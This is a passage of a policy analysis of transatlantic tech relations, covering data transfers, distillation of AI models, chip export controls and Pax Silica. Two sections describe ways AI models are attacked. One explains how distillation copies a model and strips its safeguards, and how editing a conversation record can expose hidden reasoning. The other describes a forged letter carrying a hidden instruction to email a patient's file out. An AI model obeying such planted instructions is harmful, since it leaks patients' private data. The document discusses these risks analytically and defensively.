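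The current arrangement is the Data Privacy Framework of 2023. President Biden made it possible with a 2022 executive order that limited surveillance to what was "necessary" and "proportionate" and created a Data Protection Review Court. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a national regulator, which forwards the complaint to an official in the US intelligence community. A complainant who is dissatisfied with the outcome can ask the court to review it. The complainant is told only that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, and never learns whether the agencies were watching.

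More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the American review court wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the court held that bulk collection needs judicial review afterwards but not permission beforehand, and that the American review court provides this review. On 31 October 2025, Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements. It had not ruled by late November 2026.

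### How much of the framework is left

Several of the framework's US safeguards have weakened since 2023. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat body that monitors surveillance, is supposed to check whether the agencies follow Biden's order and whether the complaints system works. In January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members. The Record reported that the board, with a single Republican left, lacked a quorum and could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work already approved. Two of the dismissed members sued, and in November 2026 James was still urging the appeals court to rule for them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

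Beth Williams, PCLOB's only remaining member, met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, in July 2026 to discuss the board's role under the framework, according to the board's news list, *Events and Press*. In a report published this year, the board's staff found the Section 702 programme highly valuable and recent reforms good for privacy. Williams has also publicly urged Congress to renew the programme. She may well be right, but a watchdog whose only member campaigns for its renewal won't reassure European judges.

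On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commission enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and EU law requires data protection oversight to be independent. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, counted 259 references to the commission in the EU's decision and declared that the whole structure had collapsed. It added that the review court sits inside the Justice Department and rests on an executive order that Trump can change at any time.

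Officials on both sides dispute this. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November that the trade commission still had all its enforcement powers. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the judgment mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and did not affect other legal tools for transferring data. The EU's national privacy regulators were more concerned, and their joint board asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Klingvall said an assessment was continuing.

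Her point about other tools holds if judges object only to the trade commission, because a company could then switch to standard contractual clauses, which European regulators enforce. If the judges instead found that the review court or the limits on American surveillance fell short, those clauses would also be at risk, as they were in Schrems II, because they expose data to the same agencies.

The General Court judged the framework on the facts of July 2023, so the later dismissals could not help Latombe much. But when a national court asks the Court of Justice whether an adequacy decision is still valid, the judges can take later events into account, as they said in the first Schrems case. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August. If a national court refers it to the Court of Justice, the judges can consider the empty seats on the oversight board and the *Slaughter* judgment.

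Congress let Section 702, the American surveillance law, expire on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue until 17 March 2027 under a certification from March 2026. After that, agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would address much of the European complaint, but the lapse is unlikely to last. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to prepare an executive order in case one is needed to fill the gap.

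Critics in Congress want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. Nobody in that debate is proposing the same protection for Europeans, so the European objection could remain even if Congress adopts the warrant requirement.

If the EU's Court of Justice restricted transfers of personal data to the United States, the damage to AI cooperation could be contained. Two testing institutes can compare how a model answers questions about viruses without exchanging anyone's medical records. But easy transfers of personal data matter a great deal for selling American AI services in Europe, and a security agreement can't protect them from a court ruling. Only changes to American surveillance law could reliably do that.

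### Copying a model through its answers

American developers worry about a different kind of leak called distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. To copy a particular skill, such as fixing software, a developer sends the stronger model many prompts that call for it and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The weaker model learns the demonstrated skills but may miss the rest, including the original's safeguards. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object to competitors distilling their models without permission.

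Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 150,000. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month.

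In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the accusation in a joint advisory. The agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three, and said the campaigns went back to late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Their support makes the accusation more credible, but outsiders still can't inspect the logs. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a Chinese model gained from them. Moonshot and DeepSeek employ strong researchers, who would have built good models anyway.

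Some evidence from China suggests that the gain is substantial. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) found that this use of US models was spreading and warned that it could undercut American limits on chip sales. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited sources who expected tighter controls on copying and the shortage of chips to hold Chinese developers back.

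So far, the American response has been mostly technical. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a trick that can draw out a model's hidden reasoning. As of mid-October, the government had not put any of the accused companies on its export blacklist over distillation. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that it had also held off on blacklisting DeepSeek over alleged help to China's military, to avoid raising tensions before a Trump–Xi meeting. The White House can hardly expect Europeans to be stricter when it puts diplomacy ahead of its own agencies' complaints.

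European governments seem to have said little about distillation. All three agencies behind the September advisory are American, and Europe has few frontier models to copy. European companies also benefit from the cheap open models that distillation may have improved. If Washington asked allies to avoid those models, it would be asking them to give up a fallback to protect American developers' revenue.

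The legal position is unclear too. Using fake accounts breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but it is doubtful that anyone owns a model's answers. Developers that trained on other people's books and websites, often without asking, are in a weak position to object when others train on their models' output. The security argument is stronger. Europeans have as much reason as Americans to object if a copied model can help with cyberattacks and has lost its safeguards.

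Preventing the copying of American models through distillation would also raise privacy concerns. To tell a Chinese proxy account from a start-up in Tallinn, a developer has to check identities, keep records of requests and perhaps share suspicious patterns with other developers or the US government. European law allows much of this for security purposes, but a company would need to limit what it collected and how long it kept it. A transatlantic agreement on distillation would have to include those limits, or Europeans would have another reason to worry about American access to their data.

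### A hospital chooses a model

A hypothetical public hospital in Ghent wants an AI model to summarise the records of 200,000 patients. It also has a research licence from a Boston biobank for the genomes of 150 Americans. The hospital can use DeepSeek's service in China, use an American cloud service, or run an open model on its own computers.

The Chinese service is the cheapest to set up but almost impossible to defend under European law. The GDPR gives health records special protection, and the EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China. The hospital could sign standard contractual clauses, but it would then have to show that Chinese authorities couldn't access the records. TikTok failed to show this with far greater resources. The American bulk-data rule doesn't cover the Belgian patients, but it does cover the 150 genomes because they exceed its threshold of 100. The biobank's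 licence must therefore forbid the hospital from selling them on to a Chinese buyer.

**The American cloud service** is lawful today if the provider has joined the Data Privacy Framework and the hospital has a proper contract and security measures. The CLOUD Act applies to the records even if the provider keeps them in Frankfurt. Encryption helps less than it does with stored files or private messages, because a model normally has to process the text unencrypted to summarise it. Special hardware can shield the data during processing, but the hospital has to trust the hardware and whoever runs it. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, the hospital would need another legal basis for any transfer and would have to assess American surveillance for itself. No American data rule prevents the hospital from using the service, but another order from Washington like the one in June could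 cut off its access to the model overnight.

**A local open model** avoids the transfer problem, since the records never leave the building. If the hospital picks a DeepSeek model, European regulators' orders against the company's app don't cover it, and no American law forbids a Belgian hospital to use it, regardless of the US government's view of how DeepSeek trained it. The hospital still has to secure its computers, pay for them and find people to run them. CAISI's hijacking result also matters here, because a forged referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to email a patient's file to an outside address. If the model can only read a record and write a summary, with no access to email or the internet, it can't carry out that instruction. The risk returns if the hospital later lets the model book appointments and answer letters.

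The hospital could also run an open model from Mistral or an American developer, which would avoid any future European restriction on Chinese suppliers. A local model like this is probably the best choice for summaries, even if it is somewhat weaker than the leading American models. The hospital might still want an American service for work that doesn't involve patients, such as finding flaws in its software.

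American and European officials could help the hospital choose a model without settling their argument about surveillance. CAISI already knows how to test whether hidden instructions can hijack a model. If CAISI and the AI Office ran that test on every widely used open model and published the results, the hospital could compare DeepSeek, Mistral and the American models on the weakness most likely to expose its patients' data.

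## Whether both sides see China as the same rival

American and European regulators distrust the same Chinese companies with people's data, but keeping data away from China costs neither side much. Chip restrictions are a harder test of whether they see China as the same rival. A government that stops its companies from selling chips or chipmaking machines to China costs them billions in sales and can expect Beijing to retaliate, so it has to believe the danger is great enough to justify the restrictions.

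### How governments describe China

The European Commission's 2019 strategy paper on China describes the country as a partner on some issues, an economic competitor, and a "systemic rival" that promotes a different model of government. The EU still uses this description, and its leaders have since added the aim of "de-risking", which means depending less on China for critical goods while continuing to trade in most others.

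American documents used to be much blunter about China. The Biden administration's 2022 National Security Strategy described China as the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do so. President Trump's December 2025 strategy calls for a military strong enough to deter a war over Taiwan, but it treats China mostly as an economic problem and favors trade that benefits both countries. Some of its harshest language is about Europe, which it says could face "civilizational erasure".

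Calcara and Meyers find Washington far more willing than Brussels to treat China openly as a threat. This is true of Congress and the AI Action Plan, but less so of President Trump, who said in November 2026, "We're having a very good relationship with China right now" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

EU members differ among themselves too. Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, and China responded by blocking Lithuanian exports. Hungary signed an "all-weather" partnership with Beijing in 2024. Germany's 2023 China strategy urged companies to reduce their risks, but in 2024 Germany voted against EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Ten member states voted for those tariffs, five voted against and twelve abstained. The vote is an imperfect measure of how threatened governments feel, because German carmakers had a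 lot to lose from Chinese retaliation.

The US and EU come closest to a common view of China on its support for Russia. In July 2024 all NATO members, including the United States and most EU countries, called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine. For many Europeans, that support is a more immediate complaint than anything China does with AI.

European voters are less aligned with Washington than their governments are. When the European Council on Foreign Relations polled 11 EU countries in 2023, 62% of respondents wanted their country to stay neutral if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, and 23% wanted to support the Americans. In its November 2025 poll, 16% of EU respondents called the United States an ally, while 20% called it a rival or an enemy. Neither question was about chips, but a European government would probably struggle to persuade these voters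 to accept losses for an American campaign against China. In the United States, the share of people who called China an enemy in Pew surveys fell from 42% in 2024 to 33% in spring 2025.

### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls. Its basic limit on AI chips is based on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Since October 2023, a data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has generally needed a licence to be exported to China.

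Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400. The score doesn't include memory speed, so it understates how well the H20, which has fast memory, runs finished models.

A licence permits a particular sale, and BIS can refuse one or attach conditions. An exporter needs a licence to send American goods or technology to any company named on the Entity List, such as Huawei, and BIS often refuses.

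These limits would achieve little if Chinese buyers could get the same chips from a factory elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington also control goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. According to CNAS (2026), this gives the United States enormous leverage because American technology is used throughout the chip supply chain. In 2020 Washington used the rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's most advanced chips, even though TSMC is Taiwanese and the chips never passed through the United States.

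Chinese developers could also get around the limits by renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, without importing any. BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, so a data centre in Finland could rent 700 H200s to ByteDance without crossing the threshold, but not 800. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

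In June, Commerce tried to control remote use of Anthropic's models directly. The November rule controls the chips that go into the data centre, a more conventional use of export law. Morrison Foerster still considers some of the bureau's claims contestable, particularly those about the legality of earlier rental deals.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The United States changed its mind several times about which Nvidia chips China could buy.

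| When | What happened | Payment to the US government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington halted H20 sales | None |
| July 2025 | Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume | Reportedly 15% of sales |
| December 2025 | Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 | 25% of sales |
| By mid-July 2026 | Nvidia had shipped very few H200s | 25% |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s | 25% |
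| Nvidia's third quarter of 2026 | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family | 25% on H200s |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them | None |

The ban on selling H20 chips to China lasted only three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Trump then agreed to sell China the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20, measured by total processing performance (TPP). On the day he announced this, the Justice Department publicised a case against people accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

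Nvidia's H200 chips bound for China passed through the United States so that the US government could collect its share through a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The chips were probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Few H200 chips had reached China by July 2026, despite Washington's approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that month that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing issued import licences case by case and required ByteDance and Tencent to keep outside mainland China most of the H200s they could buy. The $2.4 billion sales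 figure comes from Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the 25% charge applied to all of those sales, the US government would have received $600 million.

Calcara and Meyers explain American export policy by three partly competing motives: security (denying China technology it could use against the United States), industrial advantage (protecting the American lead and the companies behind it), and bargaining (relaxing or tightening controls to get something else in a negotiation).

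Security best explains the H20 ban of April 2025. Bargaining explains its reversal, which seems to have been part of a deal for Chinese rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets. Industrial advantage fits Trump's statement in November 2025 that Nvidia's best Blackwell chips would be for American companies only. Security alone would not have required excluding allies, and in practice Nvidia kept selling Blackwell chips to several of them.

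The fees are the hardest part to defend on security grounds, since a chip is just as useful to the Chinese army after Nvidia has paid 25% to the US Treasury. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese rivals. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if China is willing to stay dependent. In 2025, Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying the H20 and one other Nvidia chip. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips.

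The three motives explain past decisions better than they predict the next one, partly because different officials hold them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meanwhile complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

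In its announcement of the November rule on remote access, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS unusually credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule took effect the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

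### What the controls have meant for Europe

The Dutch government gave ASML a licence in 2018 to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but let it lapse in 2019 under American pressure, Reuters reported in January 2020. ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China. The current dispute is over its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In September 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for the more advanced of these, and a year later added some less advanced ones. The Biden administration had reportedly proposed applying the foreign direct product rule to the Netherlands if it did not tighten its controls.

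Some European policymakers suspected that Washington wanted to help American chip-equipment makers. Calcara and Meyers note that some of those companies regularly received licences to sell to China while the Dutch applied strict controls to ASML. American officials could reply that ASML had not suffered much. China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought the equipment they could still get.

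The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 treated EU countries as customers and ranked them by how freely they could buy AI chips. Ten were in the top tier, with few limits. The other 17, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states, faced licensing rules and national quotas of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, with some exceptions. A cloud company could have bought chips freely in Germany but faced a quota across the border in Poland. EU leaders feared that this would undermine the single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely.

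BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It said the rule held back American innovation and did not emphasise the effect on allies. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

Two other disputes became entangled in the autumn of 2025. The first concerned Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. At the end of September, BIS published its affiliates rule, which extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one and would have covered Nexperia.

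The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions. It said it acted because the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. Calcara and Meyers see the case as an example of Washington steering an ally, though they accept that American pressure was not the only reason for the decision.

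China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

China responded to the affiliates rule by restricting rare earth exports to the whole world, so European factories faced shortages because of an American regulation. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed between themselves to suspend both countries' measures for a year.

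Both governments have since extended parts of the truce for short periods. The American suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that China has suspended until 27 January its near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That concession covers only American buyers. Europeans are not part of the talks and have to hope that the two presidents keep getting along.

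### The bill to make allies match

Members of Congress from both parties now want to settle the ASML question by law. The MATCH Act would ban sales of DUV lithography machines anywhere in China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to show enough progress towards equivalent controls. After that, the commerce secretary would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies, but a national security waiver could allow more time for talks.

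AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill's House version appeared on 2 April 2026 and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April. It had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December.

The MATCH Act's sponsors object that American rules stop companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from servicing equipment in restricted Chinese chip factories, while the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so. The Dutch and Japanese companies can service even machines they could no longer sell to those factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Senator Pete Ricketts said this "puts American companies last", in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

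That complaint mixes security with industrial advantage, but the security argument is strong. A lithography machine can make chips for decades if somebody repairs it and supplies parts, whereas an AI chip is out of date within a few years. Servicing an old machine may therefore help China more than a new shipment of H200s would.

The Dutch are fighting the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that it went "too far" because it also covered technology that could not make AI chips. The government would try to stop it from taking effect even if Congress passed it, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had also objected in Beijing the day before, saying "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect," according to The News International's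 *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced on 4 December that he would appeal directly to Congress.

Sjoerdsma's objection holds for the simplest DUV machines, which make chips for cars and washing machines, but it is weaker for the advanced ones. A factory can print a single layer of a chip in several passes, each slightly offset from the last, to make finer circuits than the machine could in one pass. This is slow and wastes more chips, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC probably did it to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023.

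The bill also puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its breadth and its treatment of allies raise serious questions for Europe, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. CNAS is more sympathetic, pointing out that no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market, so even allies who share the concern may wait for each other. A deadline would end the waiting, but a government that gives in to a threat may enforce the controls reluctantly.

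### Do the controls slow China?

The controls have probably limited how many advanced chips China has. China holds about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its own factories can't make enough chips to close the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions.

The effect of the chip shortage is harder to see in Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Stanford HAI found in spring 2026 that the gap had almost closed in rankings based on which answers users prefer. Users may not notice differences that matter for security, and CAISI's tests found wider gaps in programming and cybersecurity. But neither Epoch AI's estimate nor the user rankings show China falling further behind each year, as one might expect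 if the shortage were decisive.

Several things may explain this. Chinese developers stockpiled chips before the controls took effect, bought weaker ones legally, learned to train models more efficiently and copied skills from American models through distillation.

Smuggling is another reason. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, the best-known suspect, in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The case contributed to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a businesswoman who had led Megaspeed. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China. If so, the controls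 have serious gaps, but the trouble Chinese developers take to use banned chips also suggests that domestic ones aren't good enough yet.

The evidence for controls on chipmaking machines is stronger. China still can't mass-produce the most advanced chips, and its lack of extreme ultraviolet machines is a major reason. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the MATCH Act, calls these controls "critical" to the American lead in computing power, according to Manufacturing Dive. The machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips because they are the size of a bus and need regular help from the manufacturer.

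But the controls have given China a strong reason to build its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced usable chips. ASML needed more than a decade to go from prototypes to mass production. China may be faster because it knows the method works and has hired former ASML engineers.

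Calcara and Meyers conclude that nobody can know how far China would have got without the controls. They are right, but some controls' effects are less uncertain than others. Limits on chipmaking machines have delayed China by several years in making the most advanced chips. Limits on chips have raised China's costs and restricted how many people its models can serve, but have done less to stop Chinese developers from training good models.

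### Who pays and who profits

Europeans fear, with good reason, that they will bear the burden of containing China while Washington makes its own deal. The United States asked the Dutch to restrict ASML, then sold China chips that it had called too dangerous to export. It provoked the Chinese rare-earth controls that hurt European factories, then negotiated the truce without Europe. In June 2026 BIS required a licence before any European could use Anthropic's Fable 5, and within months the head of BIS was reportedly rushing through H200 sales to Chinese companies.

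Europeans also can't be sure that their sacrifices would achieve anything lasting. Trump has gained little from his three summits with Xi in 2026, according to analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). If Trump wants a better result from the next summit, he could offer to relax the controls again.

The United States complains that Europe enforces export controls weakly and profits from the gaps. It is right about servicing, and ASML's growing sales to China make it hard to present the company simply as a victim. European enforcement is also uneven, because each member state licenses its own exports. Several, including the Netherlands, Germany, Spain and Lithuania, have added their own lists of sensitive technologies to the EU's common one. Calcara and Meyers advise the EU to take seriously the American concern that some members monitor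 less than others.

The complaint is less convincing as a general charge of profiteering, because American companies have also sold to China whenever their government let them. Nvidia's $2.4 billion came from a single quarter. The Dutch have also accepted losses by keeping ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, under three American administrations.

The MATCH Act would make the imbalance worse if Congress passed it alone. It covers chipmaking equipment, so the Dutch would lose sales by law while the president could still license Nvidia's chips for a fee. Other proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. Passing these with the MATCH Act would answer the strongest Dutch argument, that Washington won't accept the limits it wants for the Netherlands, though the Dutch would still object to American law applying in their country.

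Some of the Americans pushing for tighter controls hold views on China closer to those of the Dutch intelligence service, which regards it as the greatest threat to Dutch economic security, than to those of their own president. They disagree with the Dutch government mostly about who decides and who pays. More important for Europe is the dispute within Washington over whether the controls are meant to hold China back or to be traded away. The next sign of which side is prevailing may come on 10 January, when the suspension of the affiliates rule ends.

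## Where industrial interests meet and where they compete

Export controls divide allies because one country's companies lose sales that another's may keep. Building supply chains together ought to be easier, because a rare-earth refinery in Australia or a chip factory in Dresden makes both the United States and Europe less dependent on China, and both have companies that want the work. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is based on this idea, and its first year shows how far the two sides' industrial interests coincide.

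### What the members agreed to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects across the whole AI stack, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to frontier models, and "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full stack. They want to counter overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) and to cooperate in enforcing their own rules against outsiders who try to get hold of sensitive technology. The declaration does not name China, but the passage on overcapacity can hardly refer to any other country.

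None of this is binding, and the signatories did not agree on a budget, deadline, penalty or list of technologies to protect. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the partnership, nevertheless interprets the text broadly, saying it commits members to "a process" of aligning export controls, screening foreign investments and fighting dumping, according to Harici's *US forges Pax Silica alliance to counter China*.

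When the EU signed on 25 June 2026, an American order still barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, despite the US promise of access. Asked about the order at that week's Pax Silica summit, a State Department representative said that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported. The US had promised only to try to provide access, which leaves room for such an answer.

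The money is also modest. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would not buy one of ASML's newest lithography machines. The department hopes private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add much more.

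The most concrete project so far is Pax Pass, a plan to speed up trusted cargo through Panama:

1. A company that ships AI hardware or materials applies for approval in advance.
2. Each shipment carries a cryptographic record that customs officers can check.
3. AI software compares the cargo list, customs declaration and shipping records, and flags anything that doesn't match.
4. Officers inspect the suspicious cargo and let the rest through quickly.

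European exporters could benefit from this as much as American ones. Bean adds in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that tracking shipments in real time could help officials enforce export controls on AI chips. But the project was still at the funding stage in November, and Bean saw few tangible results from the partnership as a whole. He also notes that critics find its membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

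### Why the EU joined late

Seven countries signed when the Pax Silica partnership began in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in the year, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined around the June summit.

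The EU attended the first summit as a guest but did not sign. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* described this as another indication of the transatlantic rift over security and technology. The timing was bad, since in January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, though he dropped the threat within days. Among European countries, Washington had most reason to want the Netherlands. The Dutch also stayed out at first, despite repeated American approaches, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

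French officials objected to the Pax Silica initiative, describing it as an attempt to "colonize Europe" that they thought contradicted the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews. The article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which had an interest in publicising disagreement among allies.

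Meanwhile, other member states went ahead without waiting for the Commission. Sweden signed on 17 March, according to GovConExec's *Sweden Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Strengthen Technology Cooperation*. Finland joined too, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands announced their participation at the June summit. By then the Commission could only decide whether the EU itself would join Pax Silica alongside its members, which was probably a large part of why it signed.

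The Commission gave other reasons in public. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), officials expected stronger chip supply chains, better coordination with allies and new business for European companies, and argued that joining would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. They also stressed that the declaration was a political statement without legal force, which made it easier to sign over French objections.

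The Commission and the French can both be right, about different parts of the AI stack. A European carmaker becomes more independent when it buys magnets from Australia instead of China, even if an American-led partnership arranged the deal, but a ministry does not become more independent by moving its files to an American cloud company.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The US government soon wanted something broader. On 15 November 2026, at a retreat that Helberg convened, ten non-EU governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

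The signatories treat economic security as the basis of national security and define the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, components, know-how and production methods whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). "Critical infrastructure" includes the energy, transport, communications, logistics and digital platforms that the supply chains need. The governments proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Like the first declaration, this one creates no legal duties.

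Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three main objections from European governments.

Some member states wanted objective criteria for what counts as sensitive or critical, because they feared that vague definitions would let Washington press them into new restrictions in the name of supply-chain security. The port of Piraeus is an example of the problem. The Chinese state shipping company COSCO owns 67% of the port authority, and Greece belongs to Pax Silica. A port that handles chipmaking equipment could easily count as critical infrastructure, but the Greek government can't tell from the definition whether its partners expect it to monitor COSCO, limit its role or buy it out.

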